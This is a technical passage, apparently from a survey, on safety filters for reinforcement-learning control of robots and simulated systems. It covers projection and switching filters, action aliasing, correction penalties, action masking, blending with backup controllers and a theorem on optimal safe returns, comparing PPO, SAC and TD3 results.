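If the filter is part of the environment, the learning algorithm stores the proposed torque, say 0.9, together with the reward and the next state that followed. The agent then learns in a *filtered environment*, and PPO needs no changes. The policy gradient is the usual one, with $a$ for the proposed action:

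$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

If the filter is the last layer of the policy, the policy's output is the executed action $e = \phi(s,a)$. The gradient then has to pass through the filter. This is easiest to see for single-action algorithms such as DDPG, with a policy $\mu_\theta(s)$ and a critic $Q$ that values state-action pairs. By the chain rule, the two gradients are

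$$\text{in the environment:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\right]$$

$$\text{in the policy:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a \phi(s,a)\,\nabla_e Q(s,e)\right]$$

The extra factor $\nabla_a \phi$ describes how the executed action changes when the proposal changes slightly. It leaves the gradient unchanged when the proposal is safe. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that when the proposal is unsafe, the factor removes the gradient's components in the directions that the constraints block. For example, if the robot with two motors proposes driving toward the wall faster than the filter allows, a slight change in its proposed speed toward the wall doesn't affect what it does, so that part of the gradient is zero. The part for speed along the wall remains, because changing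 that speed still changes how the robot moves.

A Gaussian policy behind a projection filter is harder to describe, because much of its probability piles up at one point on the boundary of the safe actions. In general there is no formula for the resulting distribution. Gros and colleagues proved that the score of the proposed action still gives an unbiased gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat A(s,e)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

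This differs from the formula for the filtered environment only in which action the advantage refers to. Markgraf and colleagues show that this difference disappears with generalized advantage estimation (GAE). GAE uses only rewards and the critic's state values, which don't depend on which action the algorithm stored. Two agents that start with the same parameters therefore receive the same updates throughout training, wherever the filter is placed. In the experiments with A2C, the unmodified versions of the two designs had identical reported returns on all four tasks.

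The proof covers plain actor-critic updates like those of A2C. Markgraf and colleagues leave out PPO and SAC because their additional mechanisms would need long derivations. PPO's complication is its probability ratio. Suppose an update lowers the policy's mean from 0.8 to 0.7. A stored proposal of 1.0 then has a ratio of 0.54, well outside PPO's clipping range. But the executed torque was 0.3, and the probability of executing 0.3 has hardly changed (a ratio of 0.98). A version of PPO that used the probabilities of executed actions would therefore clip different samples. If PPO kept using the densities of proposals, its updates would be the same as in the filtered environment.

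Markgraf and colleagues also prove that the two designs have the same best achievable return for algorithms whose policy outputs a single action, but agents can learn differently under each design.

### Action aliasing

The torque limit of 0.3 is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean of 0.8, so the filter executes about 99.4 percent of the samples as 0.3. Proposals of 0.6 and 1.0 therefore lead to the same next state and reward, which Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing*. The two proposals have scores of −5 and +5, so if their advantages are equal, their effects on the mean cancel.

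How much this harms learning depends on what the agent still has to learn. Suppose that in this state the return rises by 1 for each unit decrease in executed torque. Without the filter, the gradient of the expected return with respect to the mean would be −1. With the filter, only the 0.6 percent of samples below 0.3 provide evidence that lower torques are better, so the gradient shrinks to −0.006.

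This gradient is too small to distinguish from noise. If the advantage estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, averaging over 2,048 samples leaves noise of about 0.11 in the gradient, which is a ninth of the unfiltered gradient but 18 times the filtered one. The mean can drift either way, and the gradient weakens as the mean moves further from the limit. At a mean of 1.0, only one sample in 4,300 falls below 0.3.

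Better statistics can remove some of the noise. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, studied actions clipped to fixed motor limits. Since all clipped proposals have the same effect, they replace their individual scores with one shared score, the gradient of the log-probability of being clipped. In the torque example, this is

$$\nabla_\theta \log \int_{0.3}^{\infty} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, da$$

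It is 0.09 with respect to the mean for every proposal above 0.3. Fujita and Maeda prove that the resulting gradient is unbiased and less noisy than the usual one, and *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) extends the result to more kinds of distribution. In the example, the noise falls from 0.11 to about 0.025, which is still four times the gradient.

Switching filters cause more aliasing than projection filters when there are several motors. For the robot near the wall, a projection filter replaces unsafe proposals with the same action if they differ only in their speed toward the wall. A switching filter whose backup controller stops the robot replaces all unsafe proposals with the same action, so the agent also learns nothing from them about driving along the wall.

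For algorithms whose policy outputs a single action, where the gradient vanishes depends on whether the filter is part of the environment or the policy. In the filtered environment, the exact value $Q(s,a)$ is the same for all torques above 0.3, so a perfect critic would be flat there and give the policy no gradient. With the filter in the policy, the critic evaluates only executed actions and need not be flat, but the factor $\nabla_a\phi$ is zero. At a corner of the safe set, where two constraints block both motors, this factor is zero in every direction.

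Markgraf and colleagues illustrated both cases with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state. They trained a critic and then let a policy take 50 gradient steps. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With the filter in the environment, it stopped at an action outside the safe set, and projecting that action onto the safe set did not give the best action. With the filter in the policy, it did not improve in the direction perpendicular to the safe set's boundary.

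They argue that aliasing does less harm when the filter is treated as part of the environment, because learned critics are imperfect. A neural network tends to smooth the edge where the true value becomes flat, which leaves some slope outside the safe set. The zero in $\nabla_a\phi$, however, is exact and doesn't depend on the critic.

### The correction penalty

The usual remedy in the filtered environment is to subtract a *correction penalty* from the reward, most often one that grows with the square of the correction:

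$$r' = r - w\,\|a - \phi(s,a)\|^2$$

With $w = 1$, the penalty is 0.16 for a proposed torque of 0.7 and 0.36 for one of 0.9. The average penalty under the current policy is 0.29, so the penalty raises the advantage of 0.7 by 0.13 and lowers that of 0.9 by 0.07. PPO then makes 0.7 more likely and 0.9 less likely, which moves the mean toward the safe torques. Averaged over all samples, the penalty contributes a gradient of −1.0, the same size as the gradient that the filter had removed.

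A fixed penalty for every intervention works less well at this distance from the limit. If the penalty were 0.25, proposals of 0.7 and 0.9 would be penalized equally. Only the rare samples below 0.3 would avoid the penalty, and the gradient would be −0.02. With the mean at the limit, half the samples would avoid it, and the gradient would be −0.5. A fixed penalty can therefore be enough when the policy is not far from safe, which may explain why Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) found in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed penalty already improved training on a simulated quadrotor.

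Kushwaha and Biron found that aliasing can prevent an agent from learning at all. They trained SAC agents on cart-pole tasks with a projection filter in the environment. Without a penalty, 4 of 10 runs never learned and finished with returns between 8 and 32, while the others reached about 136. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55 percent of the possible actions to a single action, and the critic's values varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range of actions, compared with 1.14 in a run that learned. With a squared penalty, none of the ten runs stalled.

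The penalty also changes the agent's objective. Suppose instead that higher torque is better, so the best safe torque is the limit, 0.3, and each unit of executed torque adds 1 to the return. With $w = 10$ and a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean settles at about 0.19, because a higher mean would increase the penalties for samples above the limit by more than it would increase the return from torque.

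If the filter is in the policy, a penalty in the reward does not solve the problem, because the gradient still has to pass through $\nabla_a\phi$. One alternative adds the squared correction to the policy's loss, which pulls the proposal toward the boundary of the safe set but never into its interior. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that learns the total future penalty from the proposed actions. This critic's gradient bypasses the filter and, because the total includes later penalties, can also move the policy into the interior, away from actions that are safe now but soon lead to corrections.

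### When the penalty helps

Markgraf and colleagues compared these designs on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor, navigating around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They used A2C and TD3 (a successor of DDPG), with seven training runs per setting and penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives average returns, using the penalty weight with the highest return for each modified version. The last column shows the better of the two modifications for a filter in the policy.

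| Task | A2C | A2C, penalty | TD3, filter in environment | Same, with penalty | TD3, filter in policy | Same, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −177.1 | −24.6 | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −66.1 | −50.3 | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −19.5 | −22.0 | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Energy | −14.1 | −13.4 | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Choosing the best weight after the fact favors the modified versions, and the returns vary a lot. A2C's gain of 0.7 on the energy task means little because the standard deviation was about 8. The large differences are more informative. Unmodified TD3 did much worse with the filter in the policy on every task except the pendulum. Several of those runs failed to converge, as one would expect if the missing gradient directions are a serious problem.

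The effect of the penalty on A2C depends on whether avoiding corrections also moves the agent toward its goal. It does on the pendulum and the quadrotor, where the target state lies in the middle of the safe set. On the pendulum, a penalty with weight 0.5 reduced the average number of interventions per episode from 170 to 0.5.

In the navigation task, an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal. The best route passes close to it, so the best safe action is often on the boundary, where a Gaussian policy keeps triggering the penalty. Every penalty weight lowered A2C's return. The penalty is meant to reduce interventions, but with a weight of 1, the filter intervened 100 times per episode instead of 57, and the return fell to −50.2. The energy task is mixed, since saving electricity and keeping the rooms comfortable can favor different actions.

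The penalty's weight matters even where the penalty helps. On the pendulum, raising it from 0.5 to 2 lowered A2C's return from −24.6 to −156.4. Adding the squared correction of the mean to the policy's loss worked much better there, with returns between −7.1 and −8.0 at all four weights. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that penalties usually beat this extra loss for A2C, which is true on the quadrotor but not on the pendulum. We can't use the energy results to test this conclusion, because the published figures for the extra loss are identical for A2C and TD3, which is evidently a copying error.

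Differentiating through the projection also slows training. TD3 took 3.6 times as long to train this way as with a filter in the environment on the navigation task, 6 times as long on the pendulum and 12 times as long on the other two tasks. Adding a penalty to the reward took no measurable extra time. The filtered environment is therefore the natural starting point for PPO, since putting the filter in the policy had no benefit to offset the extra computation for A2C, the most similar algorithm tested.

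### Recording the executed action

It may seem more accurate to store the executed torque of 0.3 instead of the proposed 0.9, since 0.3 is what earned the reward. For PPO this is a mistake, because the policy gradient relies on the average score being zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = \int \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, da = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

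Action probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some must lower others. As a result, the score (the gradient of an action's log-probability) averages to zero over the policy's actions. If the critic's error makes every advantage in a state too high by the same amount, the error therefore cancels on average.

This holds only if the stored actions come from the policy's own distribution. The score at 0.3 is (0.3 − 0.8)/0.04 = −12.5, and since 99.4 percent of the stored actions would be 0.3, the average score would also be about −12.5. PPO would compute its update as if the policy had sampled a torque of 0.3 almost every time, even though 0.3 is 2.5 standard deviations from the mean.

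The critic's errors then no longer cancel. If the critic's estimate for the state is too low by 0.1, every advantage is too high by 0.1, which adds −1.25 to the gradient and pushes the mean toward the safe torques. If the estimate is too high by 0.1, the error adds +1.25 and pushes the mean away from them. Either contribution is about 200 times as large as the true gradient of −0.006. Even with exact advantages, the update would be wrong, because the wrong scores would cancel about four fifths of the true gradient.

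PPO's clipping keeps each wrong step small, because the probability ratio for a stored action of 0.3 changes by 20 percent when the policy's mean moves by only 0.015. But clipping does not correct the step's direction, and the next batch has the same bias. To use executed actions properly, PPO would need the shared score of Fujita and Maeda. For a torque of 0.3, that score is 0.09 instead of −12.5.

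SAC and TD3 are less sensitive to this because their critics can learn from an action whether the policy or the filter chose it. Krasowski and colleagues therefore consider executed actions a better fit for these algorithms than for PPO. A mismatch remains if the policy update uses the critic's values for proposed actions, since the critic has no data on those that the filter changed. When Kushwaha and Biron trained SAC's critic on executed actions, one of ten cart-pole runs stalled even with the correction penalty.

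Krasowski and colleagues compared four ways of recording a corrected step on a simulated quadrotor. They recorded the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, or both the penalized proposed action and the executed action as separate samples. They averaged the results over five algorithms, including PPO, with ten runs each. Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Recording the executed action helped with a projection filter but hurt with a filter that replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones, and this was prominent with PPO. Hamilton and colleagues also got poor results from PPO when they recorded corrected actions.

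The size of the correction probably explains the difference between the two filters. If the safe torques run from −1 to 0.3, a random safe torque averages −0.35, and the stored actions would have an average score of about −29. With a projection filter and the policy's mean at the limit, the average score would be only −2.

### Mapping every proposal into the safe set

*Continuous action masking* avoids most aliasing by mapping the whole range of proposals onto the range of safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues did this for box-shaped safe sets, where it only requires rescaling each action. In *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues extended the method to other convex sets and trained PPO with three versions of it.

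The *ray mask* draws a line from the center $c$ of the safe set through the proposed action and shrinks the distance from the center:

$$e = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)}\,(a - c)$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{all}}$ are the distances from the center to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the full action range, both in the direction of $a$. If the motor's range is −1 to 1 and the safe torques run from −1 to 0.3, the center is −0.35. Proposals of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.16, 0.20 and 0.25, which lead to different results, so PPO can learn which is best. Proposals above 1 still have to be clipped to the motor's range first. At a mean of 0.8, this affects about 16 percent of samples, but the gradient in the example still grows in magnitude, from −0.006 to about −0.4.

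The mask achieves this by changing safe proposals too, which an ideal safety filter would not do. For example, it changes a safe torque of 0.2 to −0.09. Adding the mask to a trained policy would change the policy's behavior everywhere, so the agent has to train with the mask.

PPO needs no new gradient for the ray mask. Each executed action corresponds to exactly one proposed action, and the factor relating their densities does not depend on the policy's parameters. The gradient of the log-density with respect to those parameters is therefore the same for both actions, so the mask can be implemented in either the environment or the policy.

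The *generator mask* works for safe sets that are *zonotopes*, shapes in which every point is a center plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with each weight between −1 and 1. A hexagon, for example, needs three vectors. The policy outputs the weights instead of the action. If there are more vectors than motors, different weights can produce the same action, so a mild form of aliasing returns. Stolz and colleagues derive a score that accounts for it.

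The *distributional mask* cuts off the Gaussian outside the safe set and scales up the rest. The exact score of the resulting distribution is the Gaussian's score minus the gradient of the log-probability of the safe set. This gradient is too hard to compute for zonotopes, so the paper omits it. Without it, the average score of the remaining samples in the torque example would be −14 instead of zero, the same kind of bias that comes from recording executed actions. The paper suggests that this simplification may explain why the distributional mask converges slightly worse.

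The table gives the average returns for ten training runs. The first column shows how much of the action range the masks allowed on average. "Random replacement" executes a random allowed action whenever the proposal is not allowed.

| Task | Allowed | PPO alone | Random replacement | Ray | Generator | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
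| 2D quadrotor | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 3D quadrotor | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walker, power limit | 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | not tested |

Masking clearly helped in navigation and on Walker, but random replacement did about as well on the quadrotors. PPO alone failed on Walker mainly because each violation of the power limit ended the episode, and more than 92 percent of possible actions violate it. The comparison does not include projection, with or without a penalty, so it doesn't show whether masking works better than the most common remedy for aliasing.

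Masking is harder in practice than filtering because the mask needs the whole set of safe actions at every step, or at least its center and edges, while a filter only has to check one proposed action. The set also has to be convex. A car that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but not drive straight on has two separate sets of safe steering angles, which none of the three masks can handle. On Walker, computation took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as with PPO alone, and 2.7 times as long with the ray mask. Stolz and colleagues did not test the distributional mask there because it took about 170 times as long.

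### Blending with the backup controller

A switching filter can also intervene gradually. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, present AutoSafe, which executes a weighted average of the policy's action and the backup's:

$$e = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,\pi_b(s)$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on a safety margin $m$ that is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at the boundary where a switching filter would take over:

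$$\lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-m)} - 1}{e^{p} - 1}$$

A larger $p$ delays the intervention. Halfway to the boundary, the backup has a weight of 38 percent with $p = 1$ and 8 percent with $p = 5$. The agent learns $p$ along with the policy.

Suppose the backup's torque is −0.2 and its weight is 0.6. The policy's proposals, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, become torques with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Every change in the proposal still has 40 percent of its normal effect, so the agent can learn from all its samples, and it explores more cautiously near the boundary. But about 11 percent of the blended torques would still exceed the limit of 0.3, so blending needs a hard switch to guarantee safety. When the margin reaches zero, $\lambda$ becomes 1 and the backup acts alone. The policy then again has no influence on the torque, so blending helps only if it keeps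 the system away from the boundary most of the time.

Cao and colleagues tested a backup whose goal could differ from the task's. The backup always moved a cart-pole toward position 0, while the task was to hold it at 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m. With hard switching and a target of 0.1 or 0.2 m, the number of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps and the critic's error rose sharply. With blending, the backup's weight kept falling. The learned $p$ was higher for the more distant targets, which left the policy more control where the backup conflicted with the task.

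In the main comparison, which used SAC and five runs per task, AutoSafe had no violations on any of the four tasks. On a simulated 3D quadrotor, its return averaged 741, compared with 18 for the switching filter. On a walking robot, AutoSafe returned 2,015 and the switching filter 1,881, a difference well within the variation between runs. The switching filter did slightly better at regulating blood sugar. It also averaged 50 violations on the quadrotor, although it used the same type of backup and safety margin as AutoSafe. Its buffer was evidently too thin for a system moving that fast, so part of AutoSafe's advantage may come from intervening earlier rather than from smoother learning.

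## Whether filtering lowers the best return an agent can reach

Oh and colleagues prove that the most permissive filter does not lower the best return a safe agent can reach. Many researchers believe that enforcing safety at every step lowers performance. A filter takes options away from the agent, and action aliasing can weaken the gradient it learns from. Oh and colleagues consider the belief a misconception and cite four papers that express it, including the 2020 paper by Gros and colleagues on projection.

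The proof compares the filtered agent with the best policy that never fails, not with the best policy overall. For example, if the fastest route to a goal crosses a flower bed the robot must not enter, a safe robot has to take a longer route with or without a filter.

### The theorem

Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest control invariant safe set, and $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ the actions that are certain to keep the system in it. The theorem assumes an ideal filter $\phi$, which always executes an action from $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ and changes only proposals outside it. The theorem has three parts:

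- Behind the filter, the system never leaves $\Omega^*$, whatever the policy proposes.
- A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered environment.
- If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered environment, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return of any policy that is always safe.

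The first part follows from the definition of the filter. The second holds because the filtered environment is itself an ordinary environment, with fixed rules and bounded rewards. The third part needs a proof, which compares two Bellman equations. The best return from state $s$ in the filtered environment satisfies

$$V_\phi(s) = \max_{a}\left\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb E\left[V_\phi(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\right]\right\}$$

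and the best return of an always-safe policy satisfies

$$V_{\text{safe}}(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb E\left[V_{\text{safe}}(s') \mid s, a\right]\right\}$$

1. In the first equation, the proposed action matters only through the executed action $\phi(s,a)$.
2. The executed action is always safe. Every safe action is also available, because the filter executes it whenever the policy proposes it. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same set of actions.
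3. The two equations are thus the same equation. With a discount factor below 1 and bounded rewards, it has only one solution, so $V_\phi = V_{\text{safe}}$.
4. A policy's return in the filtered environment is by definition the return of its executed actions on the real system. A policy that is nearly optimal behind the filter is therefore nearly optimal among the safe policies.

The second step depends only on which actions the filter can output. The ray mask, for example, can output every safe action, so it does not lower the best return either. Blending the agent's proposed action with a backup controller's action can lower it, because some safe actions may become unreachable. If the backup's torque is −0.2 and its weight is 0.6, proposals between −1 and 1 become torques between −0.52 and 0.28, so the agent cannot apply a torque of −0.8 even if that is the best safe torque in that state.

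By the same argument, an agent with a cautious filter can still reach the best return among the policies that the filter permits, but it loses any extra return that a better policy would get from the forbidden actions. Suppose the speed-controlled robot is 2 m from a wall and has to reach a charger 0.1 m from the wall. At 1.6 m/s this takes 1.2 seconds. A barrier filter with $\kappa = 0.5$ limits the speed to half the distance to the wall per second, so the trip takes at least 6 seconds, however much the agent trains.

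### Do the premises hold?

An ideal filter requires exact knowledge of the set $\Omega^*$. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can compute this set for small systems, but for larger ones engineers usually rely on a smaller proven set or a neural approximation. If disturbances are unbounded, the set may not exist.

Every episode also has to start in $\Omega^*$. Engineers can choose safe starting states in a simulator, but a hard push can move a real robot outside $\Omega^*$ during an episode.

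The argument requires a filter that does not change over time. Filters that learn during training, such as Dyna-SAuR, break this premise because the agent's earlier experience was collected with a different filter. A fixed filter can also break it if the filter has memory. For example, a latching filter treats the same state differently depending on whether it has already latched. Adding the latch's status to the state that the agent observes would solve this.

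For PPO, the most doubtful premise is that the learning algorithm converges to a good policy. Oh and colleagues list tabular Q-learning, one kind of actor-critic method and the idealized version of SAC as algorithms with convergence proofs. They do not list PPO, which can settle on a poor policy when it uses a neural network, even without a filter. The algorithm also has to keep trying enough different actions behind the filter, and aliasing can prevent this. For example, the best return available to the SAC runs that stalled on the cart-pole was the same as for the runs that learned.

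The theorem also does not apply when training adds a correction penalty, because the penalty changes the reward. It does not cover how long learning takes or what happens if someone removes the filter. A policy that is optimal with the filter may be dangerous without it, for example if it proposes a torque of 1.0 that the filter would have reduced to 0.3.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiment

Oh and colleagues tested filtered training with a small car with two driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. On the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. On the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

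They first used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy that avoids failure and a network that estimates how safe a state is, and built two filters from them. The *value-based filter* uses the network's estimate. The *rollout-based filter*, which works like model predictive shielding, simulates up to 100 steps of the fallback policy and allows the proposed action only if the car nearly stops without failing. This filter is reliable even if the network is inaccurate, as long as the simulation is correct.

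They then trained SAC agents behind each filter, with five runs per setting. For comparison, they trained agents with CPO and with unfiltered SAC, ending each SAC episode at the first failure. The agents trained for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

No run with the rollout-based filter had a failure. Runs with the value-based filter had some, but fewer than those of either unfiltered method. On Goal, both filtered agents ended with about the same return as unfiltered SAC. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned much faster than the others and reached a higher return. CPO needed far more steps, and eventually matched the other agents' return on Goal but not the best agent's return on Circle.

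The filter probably helped more on Circle than on Goal because the reward on Circle encourages driving fast, which makes the car more likely to run wide and hit the wall. Each time unfiltered SAC hit the wall, it lost the rest of the episode, while the filtered agent kept driving and collecting useful experience. On Goal, the car can often take a short path that avoids the pillars and the wall, so the filter had less wasted exploration to prevent. Oh and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation but did not test it. Some of the gain on Circle may come from the rule that a failure ends the episode, in which case the gain would be smaller under a milder rule.

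Training the filter's networks also took 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the agent had on Goal. The failure counts cover only the agent's training, not the filter's. The extra training is worthwhile if many agents can use the same filter.

The experiment is only indirect evidence for the theorem because nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks, and the filtered agents might all have fallen short of it. On Circle, unfiltered SAC also fell short of it, since a filtered agent that never failed earned a higher return.

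### Controllers that get stuck behind a filter

Much of the evidence against filters comes from controllers designed or trained without one. Suppose a robot's controller sets its velocity directly and always drives toward a target. A round obstacle with a radius of 1 m stands in the way, with its center 3 m from the target. If the robot approaches from exactly behind the obstacle, it reaches the edge 4 m from the target, where the controller commands a velocity straight into the obstacle. A projection filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle. Here that is the entire velocity, so the robot stays safe but stops at the edge and never reaches the target.

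Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, derive exactly where such *undesired equilibria* occur. If $f_c(s)$ is the motion under the unfiltered controller, the filtered system comes to rest at a new point where

$$h(s) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f_c(s) = -c\; g(s)\,g(s)^\top \nabla h(s) \quad\text{for some } c > 0$$

The first condition puts the point on the boundary of the safe set. The second means the controller's motion and the filter's correction cancel exactly. Neither condition depends on the rate $\kappa$, so making the filter less restrictive will not remove the resting point.

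How much harm the resting point does depends on whether it is stable. In the example, if the controller drives toward the target equally strongly in both directions, any sideways displacement grows and the robot slides around the obstacle. But if the controller corrects sideways errors more than four times as strongly as it drives forward, it pulls the robot back behind the obstacle, and every robot that starts near the line gets stuck. Mestres and colleagues show that filtered systems can also loop forever or drift away without limit, even if the unfiltered controller reaches its target from every starting point.

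Tuning the controller and the filter together can largely prevent the agent from getting stuck away from its target. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) simulated a point robot inside a disk, near a round obstacle, and among five elliptical obstacles. Their initial controllers had one, one and three stable undesired equilibria, respectively. They simulated 512 filtered trajectories at a time and adjusted the controller's gains, the rate $\kappa$ and the weights in the projection to bring the robot closer to its target. After tuning, every simulated robot reached the target. Some undesired equilibria remained around the obstacles, but they were unstable. At least one undesired equilibrium is unavoidable with a linear controller and a single round obstacle.

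This does not contradict the theorem, because a policy that stops behind an obstacle earns a poor return in the filtered environment and so is not optimal there. Training behind the filter should favor policies that drive around the obstacle. A stable resting point could still slow learning, because small random movements do not move the robot away from it.

Learned policies can also stall when filtered. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, trained four SAC policies to drive a simulated car to four different parking spots, then added predictive filters without retraining. In 50 test runs, a wall blocked the spots that the policies initially preferred. With a filter that followed only the preferred maneuver, the car never hit anything, but it stopped near the wall and never parked. A second version filtered all four maneuvers separately and executed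 the one with the highest predicted return, but the car still parked in 0 of 50 runs. The paper's new filter plans one safe trajectory that is likely under the four policies taken together. With this filter, the car parked in 48 or 50 of the 50 runs, depending on how far ahead the filter planned.

Jun and Joa also bound the return that a fixed policy can lose to filtering. The bound is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the filtered and unfiltered policies, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For a Gaussian policy behind a projection filter, the bound puts no limit on the loss. The divergence is infinite because the filter often executes exactly the limit torque, which the policy has zero probability of proposing.

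### The smallest correction now can cost more later

A projection filter is *greedy*, meaning it makes the smallest correction at each step without accounting for later corrections. Suppose a drone has to change its velocity by 1 m/s in total to pass an obstacle, and the effort is the sum of the squared corrections. One late correction of 1 m/s takes an effort of 1, while ten early corrections of 0.1 m/s take only 0.1 in total. A greedy filter doesn't make the early corrections, because the actions proposed early on are still safe.

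Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, train a network to predict the total future correction effort from each state. Their filter still enforces the barrier condition at every step, but it may also change a safe action if letting it through would lead to much larger corrections later. An inaccurate network can therefore waste effort but cannot make the filter unsafe. In simulated flights of a quadrotor around two spheres, the filter roughly halved the average total effort over 100 new starting points. The experiment used a fixed controller and measured correction effort, not task return.

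The closest safe action can also give a lower return than another safe action. Suppose a policy proposes (1, 1) for two motors, but the two values may add up to at most 1. The closest safe action is (0.5, 0.5). If the return falls by nine times the squared change in the first motor plus the squared change in the second, this correction lowers the return by 2.5. Reducing the first motor by only 0.1 and the second by 0.9 lowers it by 0.9. In *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, Lin and Xu (2026) find the closest safe action using a distance weighted by the curvature of the learned action values. When the values are exactly quadratic, their filter finds the safe action with the highest value. However, those values are for an agent that acts without the filter from the next step on, so the choice may not be the best one if the filter has to intervene again.

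An agent that trains behind a projection filter can avoid much of this loss of return. It can propose the action (0.9, 0.1) itself, which the filter passes unchanged, or start steering earlier. It can learn to do so because it maximizes return over the whole episode, while the filter only minimizes the change to the current action.

PPO can also tune the filter instead of the policy. In *Learning Safety-Guaranteed, Non-Greedy Control Barrier Functions Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wijayatunga, Wallace and colleagues (2026) start with a controller that uses the least thrust its barrier and goal conditions allow at each step. They then let PPO vary how fast the barrier may fall, depending on the state. This reduced median control effort by 25 percent in a cruise-control task and 11 percent in a spacecraft docking task. No run that started inside the proven safe set failed.

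Their second step shows how conservative a proven set can be. The original controller failed from 46 of 325 starting states in cruise control and 12 of 100 in docking, all of them outside its proven set. After PPO reshaped the barrier, runs from 20 of those 46 states and 7 of those 12 succeeded. No proof covers the reshaped barrier, and the runs lasted only 20 and 50 seconds, but a filter that excludes such states may lower the return unnecessarily.

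### PPO against a known optimum

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of the theorem with PPO. One of its tasks is simple enough that the best safe controller is known. A mass moves along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the center, but its reward is highest 2 units from the center. The agent sets the acceleration, so it has to brake early enough to stay within the limit.

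FAITH learns its filter without a model. One network, $Q_h(s,e)$, estimates the worst constraint violation that will follow an executed action $e$, with values of zero or less meaning that the system can stay safe. A second network is the filter. Given a proposal $a$, it learns to output the action that minimizes

$$\|e - a\|^2 + \lambda \max\left(0,\; Q_h(s,e) + m\right)$$

where $m$ is a small margin and $\lambda$ a large weight. If safe actions exist, the result is close to the nearest one. If none exists, the second term dominates and the filter chooses roughly the action with the least harm, so it also works when an episode starts outside the safe set. PPO trains behind the filter with the task reward alone.

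The table shows the average return on this task and the percentage of safe episodes among those that could be safe.

| Controller | Return | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO behind an exact barrier filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| FAITH | −220.64 | 100% |
| FAITH without training PPO behind the filter | −230.45 | 97.5% |
| PPO behind a barrier that ignores the acceleration limit | −241.39 | 99.95% |

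PPO with an exact filter came within 0.02 percent of the best safe return, as expected from the theorem. The learned filter lowered the return by about half a percent. The larger losses came from a poor barrier and a policy that had not learned to work with its filter. From the 350 starting points where a violation was unavoidable, FAITH exceeded the limit by no more on average than the best controller did.

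Training behind the filter helped even more on a Circle task with a car robot, raising the return from 9.0 to 19.2. FAITH's filter changes while the policy learns, which breaks one of the theorem's premises. This seems to have done little harm, since training PPO from the start behind the finished filter gave similar returns on both tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid with 29 joints to walk without any part of its body entering a protected area. FAITH was safe in 99.95 percent of 4,096 episodes and kept 97 percent of the return of an unfiltered walking policy, which was safe in 80 percent. A simpler barrier filter on the walking direction, when tuned, was safe in 99.71 percent of episodes and had nearly the same return as FAITH.

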